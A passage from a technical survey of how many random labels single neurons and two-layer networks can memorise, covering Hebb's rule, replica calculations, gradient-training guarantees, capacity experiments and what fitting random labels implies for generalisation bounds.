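Spreading the effort over all the samples works better here than storing a few exactly, because a majority vote gets more labels right per choice. Suppose a single choice between +1 and −1 sets the predicted label of 101 samples. If it matches the label of one chosen sample, that sample is right and so are half of the other 100 on average, for a total of 51. If it matches the majority, about 54.5 are right on average. Compared with random guessing, matching one sample gains half a correct label however large the group is, while matching the majority gains about 0.4 times the square root of the group's size. Hebb's rule sets each weight by such a vote, since every sample pushes the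 weight in the direction that favours its own label.

Hebb's rule gives higher accuracy only above about 6.6 samples per weight. Below that, it is more accurate to fit up to 2d samples exactly, where d is the input dimension, and leave the rest to chance. At one sample per weight, a single neuron can fit all the labels, but Hebb's rule gets only 84% of them right.

For large n, Φ(√(d/n)) is about ½ + 0.4 √(d/n), so R is at least about 0.8 √(d/n). The VC dimension of a single neuron without a bias is d, so R is at most a constant times √(d/n). Abbara and colleagues used these two bounds to prove that R is of order √(d/n) for a single neuron, with no logarithmic factor.

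Rounding the weights from Hebb's rule to +1 or −1 still gives an accuracy of 53%. The best neuron with such weights therefore gets between 53% and 56% of the labels right in the running example.

### The minimum error of a single neuron

Gardner and Derrida calculated the minimum error above capacity in 1988 by extending Gardner's volume method. As Urbanczik explains, the extended calculation includes weight vectors that make errors, which the original excluded, and multiplies their contribution by e^(−β) for each error. When β is very large, only the weight vectors with the fewest errors matter.

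The result, under the assumption of replica symmetry, is a pair of equations for the minimum share of errors ε:

ε = Φ(−u), with n ∫₋ᵤ⁰ z² φ(z) dz = d,

where φ is the Gaussian density. One way to read them is to start from a random weight vector of length 1. The numbers z_i = y_i w·x_i are then standard Gaussian, and the negative ones are errors. Correcting an error costs z_i², the square of the distance by which z_i has to move, and the total budget is d. The cheapest plan is to correct all errors with z_i between −u and 0 and give up on those below −u. If the budget covers every error, u is infinite. The integral is then 1/2, so n = 2d, which is the capacity.

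Because the penalty is quadratic, correcting many small errors is more efficient than correcting a few large ones. Moving one sample from −1 to 0 adds the same penalty as moving a hundred samples from −0.1 to 0. In the running example, u is about 0.43, so the neuron corrects the 17% of samples that are wrong by less than 0.43 and leaves the remaining 33% misclassified, which gives an accuracy of 67%.

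Stojnic (2013), in *Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors*, proved that in the limit of large d, no neuron can make fewer errors than this formula predicts. The paper also derived a stricter bound, which differs from the formula once the error is somewhat above 8%. At 20% error, the formula allows 15.5 samples per weight and the stricter bound allows only 13.1.

The table compares the accuracies of the two strategies with these upper bounds, evaluated at several loads.

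| Load (n/d) | Storing 2d samples | Hebb's rule | Gardner and Derrida's formula | Stojnic's stricter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 70% | 67% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 84% | 83% |
| 20 | 55% | 59% | 78% | 75% |
| 100 | 51% | 54% | 67% | 63% |

At a load of 100, Gardner and Derrida's formula gives about the same limit as counting labellings, but at higher loads its limit is too high. Abbara and colleagues note that the replica-symmetric R shrinks only like (d/n)^(1/3), although the bound from the VC dimension requires it to shrink like √(d/n). Their calculations with one and two steps of symmetry breaking give almost identical results, which appear to follow the √(d/n) law. Abbara and colleagues did not determine the exact constant in front of √(d/n).

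Above capacity, no finite number of replica-symmetry-breaking steps gives a stable solution, so the exact calculation probably needs an infinite hierarchy of clusters. Györgyi and Reimann proposed such a solution in *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron* and tested it at one sample per weight. They counted a sample as correct only if y_i w·x_i was at least one standard deviation of w·x, which lowers the capacity to about 0.52 samples per weight. Their theory predicts a minimum error of 13.6%, compared with 13.1% from the replica-symmetric formula.

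The best weights found in simulations with 500 and 1,000 inputs had an error of 15%, down from 21% in an earlier study. The algorithm started from Hebb's rule and repeatedly adjusted the weights towards the misclassified sample closest to being correct, stopping when it could no longer correct that sample. The remaining gap may only reflect an imperfect search.

Finding the best weights is much harder above capacity than below it. The perceptron rule finds a perfect fit whenever one exists, but minimising the number of errors is NP-hard even for one neuron, as Györgyi points out in *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*. In *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, Montanari and Zhou (2024) derived the values that a class of iterative algorithms can reach in a family of problems that includes generalised versions of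 the single neuron. They describe the physicists' formula for the true optimum as non-rigorous.

### Two-layer networks

Hebb's rule also implies that, for a network with m ReLUs, the excess of training accuracy over 1/2 shrinks no faster than √(md/n). If the samples are sorted by their first coordinate and divided into m/2 equal groups, two ReLUs with nearly equal weight vectors can switch the network from one linear function to another at the border between two groups, as in the slab construction for real-valued labels. Each group then gets its own linear function, which Hebb's rule can set using the remaining coordinates.

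A group has 2n/m samples, so the accuracy is about

Φ(√(md/(2n))),

and the excess is about 0.28 √(md/n) when n is large. Ten ReLUs in the running example would divide the samples into five groups of 2,000 and get 59% of the labels right.

For threshold neurons, samples on the moment curve are a similar example. The prediction can change up to md times along the curve, so the network can divide the samples into about md consecutive blocks and predict the majority label in each. This gives a training accuracy of about 1/2 + 0.4 √(md/n).

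At moderate loads, a two-layer network is more accurate when it memorises as many samples as it can and guesses the rest than when it applies Hebb's rule to each group. If the estimated ReLU capacity of 3.812 labels per first-layer weight is correct, ten neurons can memorise about 3,800 of the 10,000 labels and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 69%. Memorising remains more accurate up to a load of about 46, compared with 6.6 for a single neuron.

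Abbara and colleagues give a rough estimate for networks of sign neurons that decide by majority vote. They expect R to stay near 1 up to the capacity, which is of order √(ln m), and then to fall roughly like

√(md √(ln m) / n).

This estimate was inferred from the capacity and the general square-root law rather than by calculating the minimum error, so it has no numerical constant and does not describe the region just above capacity.

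In their replica calculations for fully connected ReLU networks, Nishiyama and Ohzeki likewise estimated the load at which errors become unavoidable, but not how many errors there must be at higher loads. With ten ReLUs, the load in the running example is 10, well above their capacity estimate. The best accuracy should therefore lie between 69% and 100%, but there is no curve like Gardner and Derrida's to narrow this range.

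## What gradient training reaches in theory and in experiments

In an experiment, gradient training made a two-layer ReLU network memorise about 2.5 random labels per first-layer weight. At that ratio, the running example of 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions needs about 40 hidden neurons. The proofs that training succeeds require more neurons, but the best of them require only about n/d, or 100 here, up to logarithmic factors.

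### Guarantees with about n/d neurons

The first guarantees for gradient descent required far more neurons than samples. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) proved that training can succeed with only a constant factor more parameters than samples. Daniely notes that this result applies to quadratic activations and to at most about d² samples.

Daniely proved a similar guarantee for random points on a sphere with random labels, covering most common activations, including ReLU. Stochastic gradient descent memorises all but a fraction ε of the n samples with about n/d neurons, up to logarithmic factors, in about n/ε² steps. A perfect fit requires ε below 1/n, which raises the bound to about n³ steps, or 10¹² in the running example.

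The proof relies on unusual starting weights. The neurons come in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, +B and −B, so the network's output starts at zero. Because B is very large, tiny changes in the first layer can fit the labels, and the network behaves like its neural tangent model throughout training. In that model, neuron j supplies d features, the entries of ψ′(w_j·x)x, instead of the single feature ψ(w_j·x). For well-spread inputs, these d features are about as useful as d separate random features, so the width can fall from about n to about n/d.

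The logarithmic factor can be large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, traced it through Daniely's proof and arrived at a width of order

(n/d) (log(d log n))^(log n / log d).

Daniely assumes that n grows like a fixed power of d, which keeps the exponent constant. In the running example the exponent is 2, and the formula gives about 4,700 neurons before any constant factor. In 10 dimensions the exponent is 4, and the formula gives about 420,000 neurons, far more than one per sample.

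Montanari and Zhong showed that, with random inputs and random initial weights, the neural tangent model can almost certainly fit any labels if md/(log md)^C is at least n for some constant C, and that gradient descent then finds the fit.

Their simulations suggest that the logarithm comes from the method of proof. In 20 dimensions, they fitted ReLU models of many sizes to datasets of many sizes, averaged ten repetitions, and plotted the training error as a heat map. The error dropped sharply to zero as md crossed n. The labels came from a polynomial with added noise, but whether an exact fit exists for every set of labels depends only on the features, so the boundary should be the same for random labels. In the running example, that boundary is 100 neurons.

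Matching only the signs of the labels should take about half as many neurons. By Cover's theorem, md fixed features in general position can fit about 2md random labels, so a neural tangent model trained with the hinge loss might need only 50 neurons. If a large network memorises clearly more than two labels per weight, its first layer must have changed too much for this linear model to describe the network.

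### What one gradient step can memorise

In high dimensions, a single gradient step can memorise about md/log⁴ d random Gaussian samples, as Daniely proved in 2020. The network in this theorem has fixed output weights a_j of +1 or −1, and its output is Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x) divided by √m. One step changes each weight vector from w_j to

w_j + (ln d / (d√m)) a_j Σ y_i ψ′(w_j·x_i) x_i,

where the sum runs over the samples. This is a version of Hebb's rule in which each neuron weights the samples by its own slope.

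As with Hebb's rule, each sample pushes the output towards its own label, while the other samples add noise. For the absolute value, whose slope is always +1 or −1, the push is about ln d and the noise has a standard deviation of about ln d √(n/(md)). When d is large and n is at most md/log⁴ d, the noise is too small to flip any label. The network's random output before the step is at most of order √(ln d), which is also too small.

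The push is √(md/n) times the noise, so a small step from zero output would get about Φ(√(md/n)) of the labels right. With one sample per weight that is 84%, the same as Hebb's rule achieves for a single neuron with one sample per weight. The step therefore uses all md weights, but getting every label right requires far fewer samples than weights.

The theorem requires an activation whose slope averages zero, which excludes ReLU. A ReLU's slope averages 1/2, so every neuron's update includes a multiple of the same vector Σ y_i x_i, and the noise from this shared part doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. In the same approximation, a small first step in a very wide ReLU network gets about Φ(2√(d/n)) of the labels right, or 58% in the running example. Daniely leaves ReLU as an open question.

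The conditions also exclude networks of ordinary size. The initial weight vectors must be perpendicular to one another, which is possible only if m is at most d, and m must be at least log⁴ d. If the logarithm is natural, log⁴ d is about 450 when d is 100, so no width meets both conditions. Some width can meet both once d reaches about 5,500.

### A fit close to the starting weights

For smooth activations such as tanh, Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with at least 2n/d neurons can fit the data exactly with weights very close to its starting weights, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds those weights.

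Their proof also starts from mirrored pairs of neurons and zero output:

1. The n outputs depend on md first-layer weights. Mirrored neurons affect the outputs in the same ways, so only md/2 of these weights count as independent.
2. If md/2 is at least n, small changes in the weights can move the n outputs in any direction.
3. In particular, they can move the outputs to cy, a small multiple of the label list y.
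4. Dividing all output weights by c then gives exactly y.

In the running example this takes 200 neurons, as in the construction by Madden and Thrampoulidis, but here the first layer hardly has to move from its random start. As long as no output weight is zero, the region around that start also contains no poor minima, because every point there with zero gradient is a perfect fit.

Gradient descent may still leave this region and get stuck elsewhere. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues kept the neurons in mirrored pairs and let the first layer move at most a distance r. They proved that wherever an optimiser converges under these constraints, the squared error is at most of order r². Whether the optimiser always converges is again unproven.

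They compared the two kinds of training on synthetic regression data, with widths from 20 to 1,200. Ordinary training left a clearly higher error in narrow networks, while the constrained version reached a low error at every width. Limiting the movement without the mirrored pairs did not work for narrow networks. In these experiments at least, narrow networks could fit the data, but ordinary training failed to find weights that did so.

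### Where training stops fitting random labels

Nishiyama and Ohzeki measured the trainable capacity for binary random labels. Every network had about 10,000 first-layer weights, and the ratio d/m was 0.5, 1, 5, 10 or 50, so the shapes ranged from about 141 neurons with 71 inputs to about 14 neurons with 707 inputs. They varied the load α from 0.2 to 4.8 in steps of 0.2, which corresponds to 2,000 to 48,000 samples. They used ten datasets for each combination of load, shape and activation (ReLU or erf), for a total of 2,400 training runs.

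The optimiser was Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. It minimised a hinge loss with no margin, which is zero once every output has the correct sign. Training ended when the loss fell below 10⁻⁵ or after 5,000 epochs (passes through the data).

For ReLU, the final loss rose abruptly at a load of about 2.5, about two thirds of the replica estimate of 3.812, and the network's shape made little difference. For erf, the results varied with the shape. At d/m = 50, the closest to the conditions of the replica calculation, training succeeded up to a load of about 3.8, or 91% of the estimated capacity of 4.186.

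A load of 2.5 means 250 samples per neuron in 100 dimensions, so 10,000 samples require 40 ReLU neurons. This network has d/m = 2.5, which is within the experiment's range. The erf load of 3.8 would imply 27 neurons, but that network would have d/m = 3.7, where the erf load may not hold.

As the load increased, the average overlap between different neurons' weight vectors approached −1/(m−1), as the replica calculation predicts. This supports the calculation's description of how the neurons divide the task.

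Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute the gap for ReLU to local minima. In their calculation, the set of fitting weights starts to break up at a load of 0.897. But training still succeeded at up to nearly three times that load, so the breakup alone does not stop it. For erf, training failed close to a load of 3.95, where the calculation first produces a second kind of solution in which the neurons have distinct roles.

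The number of epochs rose steeply before training failed, so the value of 2.5 may depend partly on the limit of 5,000 epochs. A longer run or a better optimiser might raise it. The stopping rule, on the other hand, could make it slightly too high. If the loss is an average over samples, 10⁻⁵ at 25,000 samples allows a total loss of 0.25, so a few labels could still be only just wrong.

Friedland and Krell (2018), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, tested much smaller networks, with at most eight hidden neurons and mostly two to four inputs. They added random Gaussian samples one at a time and checked which labellings the network could learn, retraining up to 20 times when it failed. The networks could learn every labelling of about md + 1 samples, and at least half of the labellings of about twice as many. With four inputs and eight neurons, these counts would be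 33 and 66.

The first number matches the one Sakurai proved for threshold neurons, but it is less certain for the larger networks because Friedland and Krell tested only a random selection of labellings beyond 15 samples. They could have missed labellings that the network couldn't learn.

They also argue that no network, whatever its activation, can learn half of all labellings when there are more than two samples per parameter. Nishiyama and Ohzeki's ReLU networks fitted about 2.5 random labels per trained weight, which contradicts this.

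### Why wide networks do not get stuck

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared the failure of training to jamming in physics. Grains jam when they are packed so densely that they can no longer avoid pressing against each other. In a network, the parameters correspond to the positions of the grains, and each training sample corresponds to a pair of grains that must not overlap. With too many samples per parameter, training cannot fit them all and ends with a positive loss.

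In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) use this comparison to estimate how many parameters prevent training from getting stuck, for a hinge loss with a margin. Suppose training a network with P parameters stops at a minimum with a very small positive loss, where k samples still miss the margin.

1. At a minimum, the loss must not curve downwards in any direction.
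2. Each of the k samples contributes upward curvature in one direction, which leaves at least P − k directions without this support.
3. The curvature of the network's own output also affects the loss. In ReLU networks, it points downwards in about half of all directions.
4. ReLUs have kinks, and a minimum can sit on a kink without curving upwards. This stabilised 21% to 25% of directions in their measurements.
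5. The k samples must support the rest, so k is at least about P/4.

Since k cannot exceed n, training can get stuck in this way only if P is at most about 4n, so a network with more than four parameters per sample should reach zero loss. In the running example, this means 40,000 parameters, or about 390 neurons. Tanh networks have no kinks, and about 43% of directions in them curved downwards, so about 2.3 parameters per sample, or about 230 neurons, are enough.

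This is not a proof, because the percentages come from experiments and the argument assumes that the network's output stays sensitive to all its weights. The estimate is also cautious, since the 390 neurons for ReLU are nearly ten times the 40 implied by direct measurement.

Spigler and colleagues located the transition on random points on a sphere with random labels. For each number of samples, they started with a large network and shrank it until training ended with a positive loss. The input dimension, the number of layers and the choice between hinge loss and cross-entropy had little effect on the number of parameters at which this happened. It therefore seems reasonable to compare such networks by capacity per parameter, even when their shapes differ.

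### From samples per weight to bits per parameter

A label chosen by a fair coin flip carries one bit of information, so a network that fits n such labels has stored n bits. At a perfect fit, the load therefore equals the number of bits stored per first-layer weight. For example, a ReLU network at a load of 2.5 stores 2.5 bits per weight. In the running example, the 40 neurons have 4,000 first-layer weights. At the usual 32-bit precision, these take up 128,000 bits, about 13 times as many as the labels they encode.

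With V equally likely classes, each label carries log₂ V bits, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Counting bits thus makes it possible to compare experiments with different numbers of classes. It can also give credit for a partial fit. If a network gets a share A of binary labels right and its errors are spread at random, its predictions provide

1 + A log₂ A + (1 − A) log₂(1 − A)

bits per label. This is 1 bit at 100% accuracy, 0.37 at 84% and 0 at 50%.

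As Liu found in *Memory 2* (2026), two-layer networks can store about 2.4 bits per parameter. The inputs were Gaussian vectors with ten coordinates, and the labels came from ten random classes. The network had a hidden layer of variable width and ten outputs, followed by a linear layer that turned these into class scores. Liu trained it with Adam and calculated the number of memorised bits as

n (ln V − loss) / ln 2,

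where the loss is the average cross-entropy. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln V and has memorised nothing, while a loss of zero means that it has memorised all the labels.

This measure counts a label as fully memorised only if the network gives it a probability of 100%. If a network gives every correct binary label a probability of 80%, its accuracy is 100%, but it has memorised only 0.68 bits per label.

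Liu's 2.4 bits per parameter are close to the 2.5 bits per weight of the ReLU networks with binary labels, but the agreement may be a coincidence. With ten classes, 2.4 bits correspond to only about 0.72 perfectly memorised samples per parameter. Liu also counts all parameters, about half of which lie after the hidden layer, so the networks stored about 4.8 bits per first-layer weight. In the running example, nearly all the weights are in the first layer, so counting all parameters gives almost the same result as counting only first-layer weights.

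A linear layer stored only about 1 bit per parameter in Liu's tests. Liu cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type language models.

### Accuracy beyond the trainable capacity

Liu's *Memory 1* (2026) shows how accuracy falls once a dataset exceeds what a model can memorise. A linear layer was trained on 5 to 400 Gaussian inputs, each randomly labelled with one of 40 classes. With 20-dimensional inputs, it got nearly every label right up to about 80 samples. Beyond that, the number of correct labels levelled off, so accuracy fell to roughly 20% at 400 samples. The limit grew in proportion to the input dimension, from about 40 samples with 10 dimensions to 160 with 40.

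With 40 classes, luck adds only one in 40 of the remaining labels, compared with half when the labels are binary.

In the running example, memorising 2.5 labels per weight and guessing the rest gives 75% accuracy with 20 ReLU neurons and about 63% with 10. Training on all the samples at once might do better, since it can exploit chance patterns across the whole dataset.

Liu found some evidence of such patterns. Samples with a low loss before training were no more likely to have a low loss afterwards. Liu suggests that the model instead learns chance regularities in the finite dataset, just as guessing heads every time is the best constant guess for a set of coin flips with 52 heads and 48 tails.

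### Why image networks memorise fewer samples

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, found that image classifiers fit far fewer randomly labelled samples than they have parameters. They trained networks from scratch on more and more images until training accuracy no longer reached 100%, trying three more random starts after a failure. Their main dataset contained 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. The number of random labels a network could fit grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, as in the experiments on Gaussian inputs, but with far fewer labels per parameter.

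Requiring a perfect fit does not explain the low numbers, because accepting 98% accuracy hardly changed them. Stopping training too early does not explain them either. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked that the gradient was close to zero, that the loss had settled, and that it did not curve downwards in any direction. The networks had therefore reached minima that did not fit all the labels.

The images are part of the explanation, because the networks could fit more samples when Gaussian noise replaced them. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so images vary mainly in a limited number of directions. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels gives every first-layer neuron 49,152 weights, but many of these do little to distinguish one image from another. The effect is similar to confining the inputs to a subspace.

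In an experiment that merged the 100 classes of a photograph dataset into fewer, random labels became easier to fit as the number of classes increased. Each label also carries more information when there are more classes, so the gain is even larger when measured in bits rather than samples.

The table compares the measurements. Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained only the first layer, and Friedland and Krell's figure is also per first-layer weight. The other two figures are based on all parameters. Liu's number of samples is equivalent to 2.4 bits at a perfect fit.

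| Measurement | Inputs | Classes | Samples per parameter | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishiyama and Ohzeki, ReLU | Gaussian | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nishiyama and Ohzeki, erf, d/m = 50 | Gaussian | 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Friedland and Krell, half of all labellings | Gaussian | 2 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Liu, two-layer network | Gaussian | 10 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | Images | 10 | Well below 1 | Below 3.3 |

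A network can fit fewer samples than it has parameters and still store at least one bit per parameter. With ten classes, it reaches one bit per parameter when it fits three samples for every ten parameters.

### Optimiser, activation and training time

The optimiser mattered most in the smallest networks. Friedland and Krell used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With Adam or stochastic gradient descent, their networks usually failed to fit the data at all. In the much larger networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent fitted more samples than gradient descent on the full dataset when the labels were correct, but not when they were random.

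Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and label smoothing, which replaces definite labels with slightly uncertain ones, both reduced the number of samples that the image networks could fit. A method that looks for flat regions of the loss did not reduce this number, even with random labels, and it improved accuracy on new images.

Activations do not rank consistently across experiments. Nishiyama and Ohzeki found that erf networks memorised more than ReLU networks, at least when d was much larger than m. In the image networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, ReLU fitted more samples than tanh, which has nearly the same shape as erf. Friedland and Krell found similar capacities for ReLU, tanh and the logistic function, although tanh and the logistic function needed more attempts. The results may differ because Nishiyama and Ohzeki held all weight vectors to the same length, while the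 others let the lengths change during training.

Liu's two-layer networks stored more with a squared ReLU or the smooth activation SiLU than with a plain ReLU. Networks with higher powers of a ReLU should in theory store even more, but training them was unstable. With sine activations, capacity rose with frequency, as one would expect from Sontag's sine neuron, but training became unstable above a certain frequency.

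Even with a fixed activation, training becomes more delicate as a model nears capacity. In Liu's linear layer, the loss became much more sharply curved near capacity, so training needed smaller steps. The same step size was too small for the model with 10 inputs and too large for the model with 40, which memorised slightly fewer samples when trained on more than its limit than when trained on just under it. Geiger and colleagues found a distribution of errors near the jamming transition that suggests training proceeds in avalanches, which are abrupt changes in which samples the network gets right.

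Training with a hinge loss stops once every sample has reached the margin. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after all the labels are right, so experimenters have to choose when to stop. Spigler and colleagues note that such a cut-off blurs the transition, which makes capacities measured with cross-entropy depend more on training time.

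## What fitting random labels shows about generalisation

A network that can memorise random labels may still generalise well from real ones, so its ability to memorise does not predict its test accuracy. But it does rule out useful generalisation guarantees based only on which functions the network can represent. This conclusion holds while the number of samples, n, is below or not far above the network's capacity, and weakens once n greatly exceeds the number of first-layer weights, md.

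### The 2016 experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers once on correct labels and once on random ones, with the same optimiser settings. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate. The table shows their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
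|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | Correct | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs | Random | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | Correct | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLUs | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to fit these sooner than randomly labelled photographs.

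When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the chance level of 90%. The networks had memorised the wrong labels but also learned something from the correct ones.

Explicit regularisation didn't explain the difference between the two cases. Without any of it, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the chance level of 0.1%. With weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still memorised 91% of its random labels. One exception was a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which no longer fitted random labels when weight decay was used.

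### Why some guarantees become useless

Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee a low test error from the training error and a measure of the network's complexity. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote a standard result of this kind for binary labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

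where R is the Rademacher complexity, the average best correlation with random labels. The argument of Zhang and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. The network fits almost all random labels on these inputs, so R is close to 1.
2. The right-hand side is therefore about 1 or more, even if the training error is zero. Since no test error can exceed 1, the guarantee is empty.
3. R depends on the inputs and on the functions the network can represent, but not on the real labels. The guarantee is thus the same for correct labels, where the two-layer network gets half of the new photographs right, as for random labels, where it gets a tenth right.
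4. Counting only the functions that training can reach does not help, because training reached the fits to random labels too.

Their experiments used ten classes and R is defined for two, but they expect the same result for binary labels. The argument also applies to the VC dimension, which doesn't depend on the labels either.

Zhang and colleagues raised a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained network's loss can change when one training sample is replaced. Its definition does not depend on how the labels were produced, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones either.

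### How the argument depends on the load

The two-layer network in these experiments fitted random labels with about 98 samples for every hidden neuron, which looks surprising. If its first layer had been random and fixed, its 512 features could have memorised only about 1,000 binary labels.

Each cropped photograph consists of 2,352 numbers, so the first layer had about 1.2 million weights. The network had 1,209,866 parameters, or 24 per sample, and its load n/(md), the number of samples per first-layer weight, was only 0.04. A label from ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so the network had to store about 0.14 bits per first-layer weight, compared with the roughly 2.5 bits that ReLU networks stored in the experiments with Gaussian inputs.

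Photographs are harder to memorise than Gaussian inputs, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that a convolutional network with 8-bit weights could fit about one randomly labelled image for every four parameters. That is six times as many images per parameter as the two-layer network had to fit.

Zhang and colleagues offered their construction with 2n + d weights as a theoretical counterpart to the experiments, but it would need 50,000 neurons for these photographs. Baum's construction comes much closer to explaining why 512 neurons were enough. If the photographs were in general position, it would fit any binary labels on them with 22 threshold neurons and a constant.

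R stays close to 1 until the dataset exceeds what the network can memorise, then shrinks roughly like √(md/n). In the running example of 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, a network with 40 or more ReLUs can memorise the labels, so the guarantee is empty. Much narrower networks have a smaller R. For threshold neurons, the table uses the bound from counting labellings, with zero training error and 95% confidence.

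| Hidden threshold neurons | R is at most | Test error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.95 | 99% |

Only the single neuron, with 100 samples per weight, gets a guarantee better than guessing. Class-based guarantees therefore work, but only with far more samples per weight than image classifiers usually have. For R to fall to 0.1, a ReLU network the size of the 512-neuron one would need at least 38 million Gaussian samples. For threshold neurons, the counting bound guarantees an R of 0.1 only at about 3.7 billion samples.

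### Guarantees based on the size of the weights

One way around the argument is to measure how large the trained weights are instead of how many there are. Bubeck and colleagues trace this idea to work by Bartlett in 1998. Their measure is the total weight

W = Σ |a_j| √(|w_j|² + b_j²),

where |w_j| is the length of the weight vector. They prove that fitting random labels requires a W of at least √n/(8L) for inputs of length 1. L is the activation's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU. The fit only has to be rough, with a total squared error of at most n/2. Here is the proof:

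1. Expanding the squared error gives Σ f(x_i)² − 2 Σ y_i f(x_i) + n ≤ n/2. Since the first sum cannot be negative, Σ y_i f(x_i) is at least n/4.
2. This correlation with the labels is a sum over neurons. If the total weight is W, at least one neuron must contribute n/(4W) or more per unit of weight. Some w and b with |w|² + b² = 1 therefore achieve Σ y_i ψ(w·x_i + b) ≥ n/(4W).
3. Removing ψ makes the problem easier to calculate. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, the best correlation with ψ is on average at most L times the best correlation without it.
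4. Without ψ, the best correlation is the length of the vector Σ y_i (x_i, 1). The signs y_i are random, so this sum is a random walk with n steps of length √2. Its average length is at most √(2n), which is less than 2√n.
5. Hence n/(4W) ≤ 2L√n, and W ≥ √n/(8L).

The proof averages over labellings and ignores the signs of the output weights. Correcting for both could lower the constant 1/8, but the minimum would still grow like √n.

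Real labels need less weight if a simple rule separates the classes with a margin. Suppose the label is the sign of z = w·x for some w of length 1, and no sample has z between −γ and γ. Then

f(x) = [max(0, z + γ) − max(0, z − γ)]/γ − 1

equals the correct label on every sample. Its total weight is about 2/γ + 1, however many samples there are. With γ = 0.1 this is 21, while a million random labels require at least 125. With only 10,000 samples, the proven minimum for random labels is 12.5, so the comparison does not yet separate the two cases.

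A small total weight also gives a generalisation guarantee. By the same calculation, the best average correlation with random labels is at most of order LW/√n for networks with total weight W, whatever their width. If W stays fixed, the guarantee improves as n grows. Fitting random labels raises W to order √n, and the guarantee then becomes uninformative, as it should, because no network can generalise from random labels.

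Zhang and colleagues doubted that the size of the weights predicts test accuracy. They fitted a linear model to handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2% with a weight vector of length 220. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose to 390 while the error halved. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the two models used different features, and doubling every feature's value would halve the weights without changing any predictions.

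### The objection to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that newer weight-based guarantees can get worse with more data. These guarantees combine the sizes of the weight matrices, their distance from the initial weights, and the margin by which the network gets its training samples right.

In one study, researchers trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until the correct digit's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training samples. As the number of samples n grew, the test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), but the theoretical upper bounds on that error grew at least like n^0.68. Ten times as many samples therefore cut the test error by about 63% while raising the bounds at least 4.8-fold. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting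 values on larger datasets. This growth was strongest when each training step used a single sample and weaker with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, a property of all the guarantees described so far. For most training sets, such a guarantee must hold for every function in the class at once. They constructed cases where this requirement makes a guarantee useless, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces and that have almost no test error.

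In an Alignment Forum post, LawrenceC (2026) explains their linear example. Each input has a weak signal that always matches the label, and D coordinates of Gaussian noise, with D much larger than n. Each input's noise has a length of about 1. One gradient step from zero gives w = Σ y_i x_i, which is Hebb's rule. A sample gets the right label if y w·x is positive.

For concreteness, let D be 100n and let the signal contribute 0.5 to y w·x. The table shows what else contributes.

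| Sample | Signal | Its own noise, stored in w | Noise of other samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 0.5 | 1 | ±0.1 | About 1.5 |
| New sample | 0.5 | 0 | ±0.1 | About 0.5 |
| Training sample with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | ±0.1 | About −0.5 |

The classifier gets almost every new sample right, but it gets every training sample wrong once the noise is reversed. Reversed Gaussian noise is as likely as the original, so the reversed training set is as typical a dataset as the original one. A uniform guarantee has to cover the classifier on the reversed set, where its error is 100% although its true test error is close to zero. The guarantee must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between the two errors, which makes it useless.

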